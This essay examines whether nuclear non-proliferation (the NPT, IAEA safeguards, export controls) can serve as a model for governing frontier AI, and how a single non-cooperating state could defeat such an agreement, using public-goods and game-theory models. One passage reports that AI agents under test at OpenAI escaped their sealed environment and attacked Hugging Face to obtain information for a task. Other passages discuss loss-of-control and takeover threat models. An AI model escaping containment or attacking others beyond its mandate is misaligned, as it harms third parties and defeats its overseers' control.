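# Nuclear weapons as a model for governing AI, and the problem of the state that will not cooperate

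## The nuclear rules, frontier AI and the comparison between them

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. It relies mainly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968; inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); export controls agreed among supplier states; and the prospect of sanctions or force against a state that cheats. Since 2023, company heads, UN officials and security scholars have looked to this system for ways to govern advanced artificial intelligence. The usual objection is that a single holdout (a state that stays outside an agreement, leaves it or secretly breaks it) could undo the work of the coalition, the states that have accepted a limit and try to uphold it. Whether that is right depends on how the nuclear system works and how much of it has a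 counterpart in AI.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than was feared, which explains the interest in nuclear rules as a model for AI. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine have the bomb: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, pointed out in Asterisk in 2023 that almost every other invention of the 1940s, from the jet engine to the computer, has spread throughout the world. He gives most of the credit to governments that weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb and decided against it, a choice that treaties, controls and alliances encouraged. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the controls, because they worked mostly on states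 that could live without the weapon.

### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear bomb splits the atoms of a heavy element in a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. Very few substances can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. The two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, together called fissile material. Secrecy did not protect the knowledge of how to build a weapon for long, and North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa all built one with modest means. Fissile material remained hard to obtain because neither kind occurs in nature in a form usable in a bomb.

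Enrichment is the uranium route to a bomb. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in weight. Most modern plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift outwards. The operators pass the slightly enriched remainder to the next machine, and so on through thousands of them. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. The same machines can produce both, and well over half of the work needed to reach weapons grade goes into turning natural uranium into reactor fuel. A state with a civilian enrichment plant is therefore much nearer to a bomb than one would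 guess from the percentages.

Reactors produce plutonium when uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons and some of it turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. To reprocess the fuel, workers behind heavy shielding chop it up by remote control, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically. Reprocessing also has civilian uses, since plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel. A bomb needs only a small amount of material. For planning purposes the IAEA assumes that a state could make a first bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

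Both routes require large, specialised plants, and both leave evidence. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, stress that nuclear materials have unique, measurable signatures, so inspectors can detect hidden work from minute traces. Governments can therefore tolerate the spread of nuclear knowledge if they control the material. Much of the argument about AI concerns whether it has an ingredient that can be detected and controlled in the same way.

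### What the members of the treaty promise

The NPT entered into force in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States (first test in 1945), the Soviet Union, now Russia (1949), the United Kingdom (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has since built nuclear weapons. An amendment needs the votes of all five, among others, so a newcomer is unlikely to get the list changed. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

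The five promise in Article I not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The other members promise in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires these other members, but not the five, to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts this material to weapons. The article also bars all members from supplying fissile material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

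In return, the non-nuclear members get two things. Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race, but sets no timetable. Article IV has proved the more awkward of the two because it leaves room for national enrichment and reprocessing, so a state can keep all its obligations and still come, in Robichaud's phrase, "a screw's turn" from a weapon.

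Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council. The notice must describe the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised the member's supreme interests, and the member alone judges whether such events have occurred. The treaty originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 the members made it permanent but kept the right to withdraw. The treaty sets no penalty for violating it or leaving it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

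### Inspectors and exporters

The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the treaty and after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. It is far weaker than the body the United States had proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed. Under that plan, an international body would have owned dangerous atomic facilities. The IAEA's job is to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that it stays peaceful.

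A state declares its nuclear material and where it is kept, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration. They visit sites, count and weigh items, take samples, seal containers and install cameras, then compare what they find with the state's records. The declaration is the weak point, because under a basic safeguards agreement the state itself chooses what to declare. In the 1990s the world learned that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but only in states that accept it. Robichaud counted about 140 of these in 2023. The agency has no troops and cannot impose fines. It can only refer a breach to governments, and as a last resort to the Security Council.

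The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers the sellers in the nuclear trade. It began as the London Club in 1974, the year India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device and so showed that civilian help could lead to a bomb. In the same year exporters drew up a "trigger list" of items that a supplier may sell only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on them. The group's members are exporting states that agree on guidelines for sensitive sales, and each writes them into its own law. The guidelines are voluntary, and the NPT does not mention the group. It still matters because even a state that refuses every treaty has to buy special steel, pumps and machine parts from a supplier.

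### Training, compute, weights and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a training run is the process that produces one. The model is an enormous mathematical function full of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text and computer code, have it predict the next fragment, measure the error and adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of fragments, then train the model further on tasks with checkable answers and on the behaviour they want. A run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers discover much of what a model can do only by testing it afterwards, whereas the operator of a centrifuge plant knows in advance how enriched the uranium will be.

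Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and by extension the chips that perform it. It is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetical operation on two numbers. A common rule of thumb for training is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total in FLOP, N is how many adjustable numbers the model has and D is how many text fragments it is trained on. A model with one trillion adjustable numbers, trained on 20 trillion fragments, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 9,500 years to perform them, and 35,000 such chips would take about a hundred days. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that more than a decade of evidence now supports scaling laws, the observed regularity that general capability rises with computing power. If he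 is right, whoever controls large clusters of chips has a say in who can build frontier AI.

Model weights are a model's adjustable numbers as they stand when training ends. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without paying for the training. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice a theft, and a developer who publishes the weights cannot take them back. After the American elections of November 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked Congress to act on this. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. A state that steals ten kilograms of uranium, by contrast, gets only that amount, and the owner's stock shrinks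 by ten kilograms.

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used the word for systems far beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Wilkins (2026), in *Urgent Calls To Halt AI Race Grow*, adds that such a system would improve itself, and warns that President Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI. The double meaning can mislead a reader of American statements from 2026, because a limit on superintelligence concerns something that nobody has yet shown to exist, while a limit on frontier AI would bind companies at once. Wilkins wrote the article in response to a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who predicted that superintelligence "is arriving" and whose job is to build it.

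### Who compares AI with the bomb, and what for

The best-known proposal came from OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards and restrict their deployment. They expected tracking of compute and energy use to help make this workable, and they wanted models well below the threshold to be exempt from this oversight. Companies could start voluntarily, individual countries could follow, and the international agency would come last.

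The same three men doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence altogether, because the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of builders was rising. A halt would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. Their agency would therefore supervise development that they expected to go ahead anyway. They also suggested a stricter measure, an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year. This limit is much more vulnerable to a holdout than a safety audit is, because a state outside the agreement could overtake those who complied.

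Within days of the OpenAI post, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all signed it. Hassabis told the *Guardian* that October that he could imagine a scientific panel like the one on climate change, followed one day by an equivalent of the IAEA to audit AI systems. Elon Musk had compared AI with nuclear weapons much earlier, in a tweet of August 2014 that called AI potentially more dangerous, but he was describing the size of the danger and proposed no agency. In 2023 he backed a call for a six-month pause in AI experiments.

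VOA reported that in June 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. A month later, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) was more guarded and named the IAEA as only one possible model, beside the civil aviation organisation and the climate panel, which have very different powers. Earlier in the speech he had listed three things that make AI hard to govern: powerful models were already in public hands, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world leaving almost no trace. Two of these are direct arguments against nuclear-style inspection.

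Amodei has used the comparison in two ways. In January 2026, when Washington was about to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he said that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He was arguing for withholding an input to AI from rivals. His June essay applies the comparison to future AI systems. For now, he wants rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block a release. He writes that the strongest systems might later, "perhaps relatively soon", look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and call for harsher measures.

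By then the comparison had become common. Analysts have likened AI to electricity, to contact with extraterrestrials and to at least fifty other things, according to a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, and the nuclear analogy has prevailed. Guterres uses it to argue for restraint, but part of its popularity comes from American officials who use it to argue for speed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a race for advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

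Calls for control of AI grew in the autumn of 2026. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, cited nuclear weapons among the global risks that governments have managed before and wanted the same done for AI. A candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general also called for AI to be regulated in a similar way to nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Yet most proposals asked for much less than an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists those that leaders brought to the General Assembly in September, including a risk-assessment framework, a UN convention, and compulsory testing and incident reporting. In November Guterres asked member states to begin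 discussing a common framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*), which he wanted ready within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

The two leading AI powers had meanwhile set out their positions. Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and meant to keep the American lead (Reuters, *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). At the Security Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted international cooperation to concentrate on sharing best practices, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Fu's position sounds closer to the nuclear model, but a government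 commits itself to little by calling for frameworks until it is asked to let others inspect its data centres.

### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who compares AI to nuclear weapons may be claiming that the dangers are similar in size, that rival states face similar strategic pressures, or that the same policy tools would work. People switch between these claims without saying so. Evidence for one does little to support the other two, so each needs to be tested separately.

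The danger from AI has to be judged by what AI systems can do and how they fail, which the history of the NPT cannot show. Hiroshima and Nagasaki proved the danger of nuclear weapons. In June 2023, Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk, and regarded many of the fears as hypothetical. Part of that judgement is now out of date, because loss of control has happened on a small scale. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their sealed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. War on the Rocks contrasts this episode with the strict custody of nuclear warheads. A break-in at one company is still far less serious than a nuclear war, and the claim that AI is equally dangerous remains a forecast about more capable systems.

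The claim about strategic pressure depends on whether governments think a lead in AI would be decisive, and whether progress on one side makes the other hurry. Trump's insistence on the American lead suggests that they do, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers commissioned by Perry World House and RAND, treats US-Chinese competition for AGI as a possible source of instability in its own right. But Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and blamed choices the companies themselves had made (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). AI also differs from nuclear weapons in a way that could favour restraint. Robichaud notes that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb primarily as a common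 threat. An AI that escaped its developers' control would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else, and a government that believed this would have a selfish reason to slow down, provided that its rival did too.

Whether the same tools would work for AI depends on whether it has an excludable input, meaning an ingredient that its owners can keep from others and that has no easy substitute; whether parties can verify that others are keeping an agreement; and whether a coalition that catches a cheat could still stop it. Robichaud suggests that compute could be the choke point that fissile material is for bombs, but notes that IAEA inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like, whereas nobody has agreed which AI activities are unsafe. Afina and Lewis reject the nuclear model outright for a technology that is mostly software, and Watson, in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*,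 faults the model on its nuclear record. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic notes that the verification regimes for earlier arms treaties took decades to build, and it does not expect AI to allow that much time.

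These distinctions affect which policies an official will support. An official who accepts only the claim about rivalry will want to keep chips from the other side but will see no reason to admit inspectors at home. One who fears the technology itself, whoever owns it, will want a limit that binds both sides, and must then consider what happens if one capable state refuses it.

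## When one state is enough to defeat an agreement

One country's refusal to join can defeat some agreements entirely but does little harm to others. Economists who study public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed, trace the difference to how individual efforts combine to produce the result. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally assumed the efforts add up. He pointed out that the result for everyone may instead depend on the smallest effort or on the largest. The economist Scott Barrett applied this distinction to states in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

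The effect of cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the total cut, wherever the cuts take place. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their refusal to matter much. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, where the least cooperative country determines the result for all. As long as the virus circulated in one country, every other country had to guard against its return. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, since one successful interception protects the whole planet.

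Suppose that five countries can each contribute up to 10 units of effort. Four contribute all 10 and the fifth contributes nothing. The table shows how this holdout affects the result in each case, where x₁ to x₅ are the countries' contributions and X is the result they share.

| How efforts combine | Formula | Example | X if all contribute | X if one refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅ | Cutting emissions | 50 | 40 |
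| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, x₅) | Eradicating smallpox | 10 | 0 |
| Single best effort | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, x₅) | Deflecting an asteroid | 10 | 10 |

When countries' efforts add up, one refusal reduces the result by a fifth. When the result depends on the weakest effort, one refusal reduces it to nothing. When a single best effort is enough, one refusal makes no difference unless the country that refuses is the only one with a suitable rocket.

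Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary effort falls less far short in weakest-link problems than in the ordinary case, where efforts add up. In the ordinary case, a country that contributes nothing saves money and still enjoys what the others provide, but in a weakest-link problem its shortfall lowers the result for itself as well. The temptation to leave the work to others is greatest where one effort is enough. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested all three rules, and the results strongly confirmed this ordering. The reasoning holds for members that want the shared result and can provide their part of it. A member that lacks either the wish or the means can still ruin the result for everyone.

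The campaign to eradicate smallpox nearly failed, mostly for lack of means, even though the benefits far exceeded the cost. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett puts the extra cost of eradication at about $100 million, spread over some ten years, and the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year, a return of 459 to 1 at a discount rate of 3 per cent. The last country to harbour the disease also had a strong reason to get rid of it, since it could then stop vaccinating. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) explains that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, and the money to help them proved hard to raise. These were poor states, and donors could help them. A state that breaks a ban on advanced AI would more likely be rich and technically strong, so foreign aid would not solve the problem.

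### Why a ban behaves like an eradication campaign

If a technology endangers everyone once anybody has built it, preventing the danger requires every capable state to refrain. If rᵢ is 1 when state i refrains and 0 when it goes ahead, everyone is safe only while min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = 1. Building the technology, by contrast, is a single-best-effort problem, because one successful project anywhere is enough.

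Barrett classes nuclear non-proliferation as a problem of "mutual restraint", not as a weakest-link problem. His table of global public goods, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces in an article on superintelligence, groups it with the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear tests. The table does list securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link problem. "Mutual restraint" means that states have to hold back, but the term does not specify how much damage one breach causes. With nuclear weapons, one breach is bad but does not end the whole effort. The NPT has remained in force although four nuclear-armed states are outside it. A ban on AI is a weakest-link problem only if one breach would be far worse than that.

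The difference also affects the choice of legal instrument. Barrett doubts that treaties suit weakest-link goods, because a treaty binds only the states that join it and these goods require every state to take part. His table instead lists World Health Assembly resolutions, UN Security Council resolutions and customary law. A Security Council resolution could bind a small state that had not signed a treaty, but the United States or China could veto any resolution aimed at itself.

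### What has to be true of the holdout

A single holdout defeats a coalition only if it can build the system, the result harms the other states or lets the holdout dominate them, and nobody stops it in time. A coalition that can prevent any one of these conditions can tolerate a refusal. People who conclude that an agreement is worthless because some state will refuse have usually taken at least one of the three for granted.

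Few states have the capability to defeat an AI ban. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect that only well-resourced states in control of AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants could try to build the first superintelligence. They think the United States, working with allies, is best placed to do it, and that China may be able to compete. Most other governments could refuse to sign without changing the outcome. This makes an AI ban easier to negotiate than the eradication of a disease, which required action in the poorest countries. More states could matter, though, if companies moved to wherever the rules were laxest. Barrett's weakest-link examples include the reflagging of ships, in which owners escape strict rules by registering their ships in a more permissive state. A country without an AI industry could host developers in a similar way if it had enough electricity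 and could import the chips.

A state that ignores the agreement can gain a capability, such as a better translator or even a better drone, without making everyone else's restraint pointless. If a system fails and hurts only people in the state that built it, that is a tragedy for that country, but the coalition's limit still protects everyone else. The holdout argument applies only if a state can build a system whose effects cross borders on a scale that the coalition's restraint cannot offset.

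Whether anyone can stop the project depends on how early others notice it and how long it still has to run. If a project takes three years and foreign governments discover it after one, they have two years to try persuasion, sanctions, sabotage or force. If the holdout starts from stolen model weights, it may need only months. If the United States or China became able to build such a system, other states would have few safe ways to stop it, so for these two the argument depends mainly on what their systems would do to everyone else. For a small state, it is more likely to depend on whether the state can build the system at all, and on how quickly its neighbours or the great powers react.

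### How small chances accumulate

Even if every capable state is very likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply for years can be low. As an illustration, suppose that each capable state has a 1 per cent chance in any given year of going ahead despite the agreement, and that each decides independently of the rest. A state then refrains for a year with probability 0.99. For n states to refrain for T years, this has to happen n × T times in succession, so the chance that at least one state goes ahead is

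P = 1 − 0.99ⁿᵀ

Over ten years this comes to 26 per cent for three states and 63 per cent for ten. The 1 per cent is an invented figure, because nobody has measured the yearly chance. The formula does show that doubling the number of capable states has the same effect as doubling the time the agreement has to last.

The calculation assumes that states decide independently, but their decisions tend to move together because governments read the same research, face the same crises and watch one another. In the extreme case, where all ten states always make the same choice, the ten-year chance of a breach would be just under 10 per cent, the same as for one state alone, but a breach would bring ten projects at once. Alarm can also raise the yearly chance of a breach above its level in calmer times, because a state that suspects a rival of preparing to go ahead becomes more likely to do so itself.

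Giving all ten states the same risk is another simplification. If one state had a 10 per cent yearly chance and the other nine had none, the average would still be 1 per cent and the ten-year figure would be 65 per cent, about the same as before. But diplomats would then have to win over one government instead of ten. The yearly chance is also unlikely to stay constant. If superintelligence becomes cheaper to build, as OpenAI's leaders expected in 2023, more states will be able to build it over the decade, and each will be more tempted to do so.

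The illustration also counts attempts, not all of which would defeat the agreement. Some would produce nothing dangerous, and others would meet resistance. If the coalition stopped half of them, the figure for ten states would fall from 63 to 39 per cent. That is still too high for anyone who expects a single success to be catastrophic, but it might be acceptable for a danger that others could contain.

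### Honest mistakes and the unilateralist's curse

A government need not be selfish or reckless to breach an agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty advanced nations can each cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the planet cools by almost one degree. When several actors can each take a step alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them, even if they are all trying to serve the common good. This is the unilateralist's curse, named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

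In this model, V* is the true value of going ahead for everyone together, and a negative value means harm. Each actor estimates V* with a random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor then acts wrongly only if its error is larger than +1, which happens with a probability p of about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one of N actors acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For five actors this is 58 per cent, although each alone would judge correctly 84 per cent of the time.

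The result depends heavily on how uncertain the actors are. If better evidence halved the standard deviation of the errors to 0.5, the chance of a mistake by at least one of the five would drop from 58 to 11 per cent. There is more uncertainty about the dangers of AI than there was about those of the bomb. By the end of 1945 no government could doubt what a nuclear explosion does to a city, whereas experts still disagree about how dangerous the next generation of AI systems would be and how well their developers could control them. Shared testing and data would therefore help, even between rivals. They would not eliminate the problem, because people often still disagree about the value of a project after seeing the same facts, as Bostrom and colleagues point out.

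An actor can also correct for the curse without communicating, by considering what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In a variant of the model where the true value is uncertain, the best policy for four actors is to go ahead only if the estimated value exceeds 1, rather than 0. Voting does even better. In the illustration with five actors, a majority would go wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. But voting helps only if the outvoted state complies, so it does not solve the problem of a holdout.

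The curse can work against an agreement in another way. If a treaty enters into force only when every state has ratified it, the state with the most pessimistic estimate of the treaty decides the outcome, and one mistaken refusal can block a good agreement. Drafters who insist on unanimity because they fear a holdout give each potential holdout a veto. They can avoid this by letting the treaty start with fewer members, but some capable states are then free to go ahead for a period.

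How far this should count against acting alone is open to dispute. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule of conformity, because much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whose contemporaries disapproved. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A reply on an internet forum, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, bases its argument on this concession. But the world was able to learn and recover from most past unilateral ventures that went badly, so they are poor evidence about an action that might be impossible to undo. The curse would be a reason to fear a single holdout only for actions like that. The model also assumes that actors are altruistic, whereas governments usually count benefits to themselves more heavily than harm to foreigners. A real state would therefore go ahead in some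 cases where an altruistic one with the same evidence would not.

### Harm that others can deter and harm that they perhaps cannot

When North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, other states became less safe but could still protect themselves. North Korea's leaders know that a nuclear attack on the United States or an American ally would probably bring retaliation that ended their rule. Katzke and Futerman describe how fear of retaliation restrains even much stronger powers, since the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to lose a major city in it. Each new nuclear state adds to the chance of war, accident or theft, and deterrence may one day fail. But the harm is roughly additive, so it is worth keeping the number of nuclear states at nine even though it is too late to keep it at five.

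An uncontrolled superintelligence, if one is possible, would be a different kind of adversary. Deterrence requires someone who understands a threat, has something to lose and can hold back. A government that had lost control of its system could not call it off, however frightened it was, and bombing that country's cities would not necessarily stop copies running elsewhere. The system itself might have no population or territory to threaten. It would still need chips and electricity, which states could try to cut off, and other AI systems might help contain it. States therefore might be unable to deter it, but this is not certain. They could in any case threaten its builders beforehand, while a government could still decide to stop.

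Some nuclear threats cannot be deterred either. A terrorist group with stolen fissile material may have no territory to retaliate against, which helps explain why securing the material is a weakest-link problem even though non-proliferation as a whole is not. Conversely, if an AI system remains under its government's control, other states can deter its use by threatening that government, unless the system is powerful enough to disable their deterrent.

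### Accident, dominance and the spread of weights

A holdout's AI project could harm others if its developers lose control of the system, if they keep control and use it to dominate them, or if somebody else gets the weights. A coalition would need a different defence against each.

A holdout with a system capable of doing damage beyond its control could cause an accident even if it were behind its rivals, and so could a member of the coalition. An agreement that leaves one state outside still reduces this danger, because fewer projects mean fewer chances of an accident, much as in the calculation with three states and ten. That reduction may not be enough if one accident would be catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes the danger worse, because states in a hurry move people and money from research on control to research on capability.

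Dominance is harder for the holdout to achieve, because it must both keep control of its system and gain a lead large enough to overpower the rest. Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive military advantage over nuclear powers would require a sudden leap in capability and a way to undermine nuclear retaliation. A state that was somewhat better at logistics, hacking and weapons design, but still vulnerable to a few surviving missiles, would be stronger but unable to dictate terms. They add that a leap fast enough to give dominance would also make loss of control more likely, because methods of control that worked on earlier systems might fail on the new one, with little time to invent others. A government that refuses a limit in order to dominate may therefore lose control of its system instead. This applies equally to the United States and China, and each would have reason to fear the other's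 success.

The spread of weights can defeat a coalition even if the holdout means no harm and makes no mistake in its own use of the system. A state might publish the weights on principle, sell them or fail to guard them. The nearest parallel in Barrett's work is antibiotic resistance. If doctors in one country prescribe antibiotics carelessly, resistant bacteria can develop there and travel, so good practice elsewhere gives only partial protection. Careless custody of weights would have a similar effect, although a thief would also need enough chips to run the model. Each copy can let another state run a dangerous system it could not have built, and so add to the number of actors in the illustrations above. Leaks can also come from coalition members. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project lost key information to Soviet spies, and they expect a secret American AI project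 to help its rivals in the same way.

### If the advantage comes only gradually

If AI makes a state richer and better armed year by year, as electricity and the railways did, rather than overnight through a single system, Katzke and Futerman accept that other states could probably maintain rough military parity with projects of their own. Knowledge would cross borders, and a country could stay competitive without being at the technical frontier. Other states would also see a growing lead early enough to respond. Katzke and Futerman's warnings about a race instead assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. The claim that one holdout is always enough to defeat an agreement depends on the same unproven assumption, at least where states fear domination.

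If the holdout's advantage grew gradually, a coalition could survive its refusal in several ways. It could restrict trade with the holdout, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with non-members. According to Anomaly, that treaty penalised countries outside it once enough others had joined, and the penalty became more serious as membership grew. The coalition could also spend more on defence, for example by using its own permitted AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in its computer networks. Some of this work needs only one successful effort. AI Impacts grouped the technical problem of controlling a superintelligence with asteroid defence, because one country might find it worthwhile to solve the problem for everybody. A coalition that found a reliable method could publish it, and even the holdout would have a selfish reason to adopt it.

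If all this failed, the coalition could loosen its own limit and catch up. To do so, it would have to keep its engineers, chips and research ready, and its members would need to agree in advance how large a lead they could tolerate. Without such a provision, a slow advantage could become as dangerous as a sudden one, since a state that improves its systems for ten years while its rivals stand still will end up far ahead. An agreement with this provision may only delay the technology, but a delay of several years would still be useful if researchers used the time to learn how to control the systems.

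This reassurance applies much less to accidents. Even if capability rises smoothly, control can fail suddenly once capability reaches a particular level. A holdout that was only slightly ahead could reach that level first, and so could a coalition member hurrying to catch up. Progress may also not remain gradual. Katzke and Futerman mention automated AI research as a possible cause of a sudden leap, because systems that improve their successors could shorten each step. A coalition might spend years facing a rival whose lead it could tolerate, and then have very little time to discover that the lead was no longer tolerable.

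## Why a state would stay out, and how the fear of one spreads

A coalition can fail before any holdout has built anything, because its members act on what they expect a rival to do. Their reaction depends on how dangerous their leaders think an advanced AI system would be and what they think it would win them. Depending on those beliefs, two states choosing whether to build or refrain can be in what game theory calls a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or a game of chicken. It matters which game the leaders believe they are in. A promise to refrain can hold in an assurance game, because each state prefers to refrain if the other does. The same promise fails in a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by building regardless of what the other does.

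### One choice and three games

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a superintelligence. A state that builds one and keeps control of it can dominate the other, an outcome worth 1 to the dominant state and −1 to the other. A catastrophe is worth −9 to each state, and if both refrain, each gets 0. Leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent whether one state builds or both do. If both build and there is no catastrophe, each is equally likely to dominate.

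A state that builds alone can then expect a payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.0. If both build, the chances of dominating and being dominated cancel out, which leaves 0.2 × (−9) = −1.8. A state that refrains while its rival builds can expect 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−9) = −2.6. The table shows the payoff to the state that chooses the row.

| Assurance game (20% risk) | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
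|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −2.6 |
| Build | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Katzke and Futerman think the contest for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by matching the other, whether that means building or holding back, though both would rather that neither built it.

If leaders put the risk at 5 per cent and everything else stays the same, they face a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma (5% risk) | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
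|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −1.4 |
| Build | 0.5 | −0.45 |

Each state now does better by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and end up with −0.45, although both would have preferred 0. Reassurance does not help, because a state would still build even if it were certain that its rival would refrain. Only a penalty for building or a reward for refraining could change its mind.

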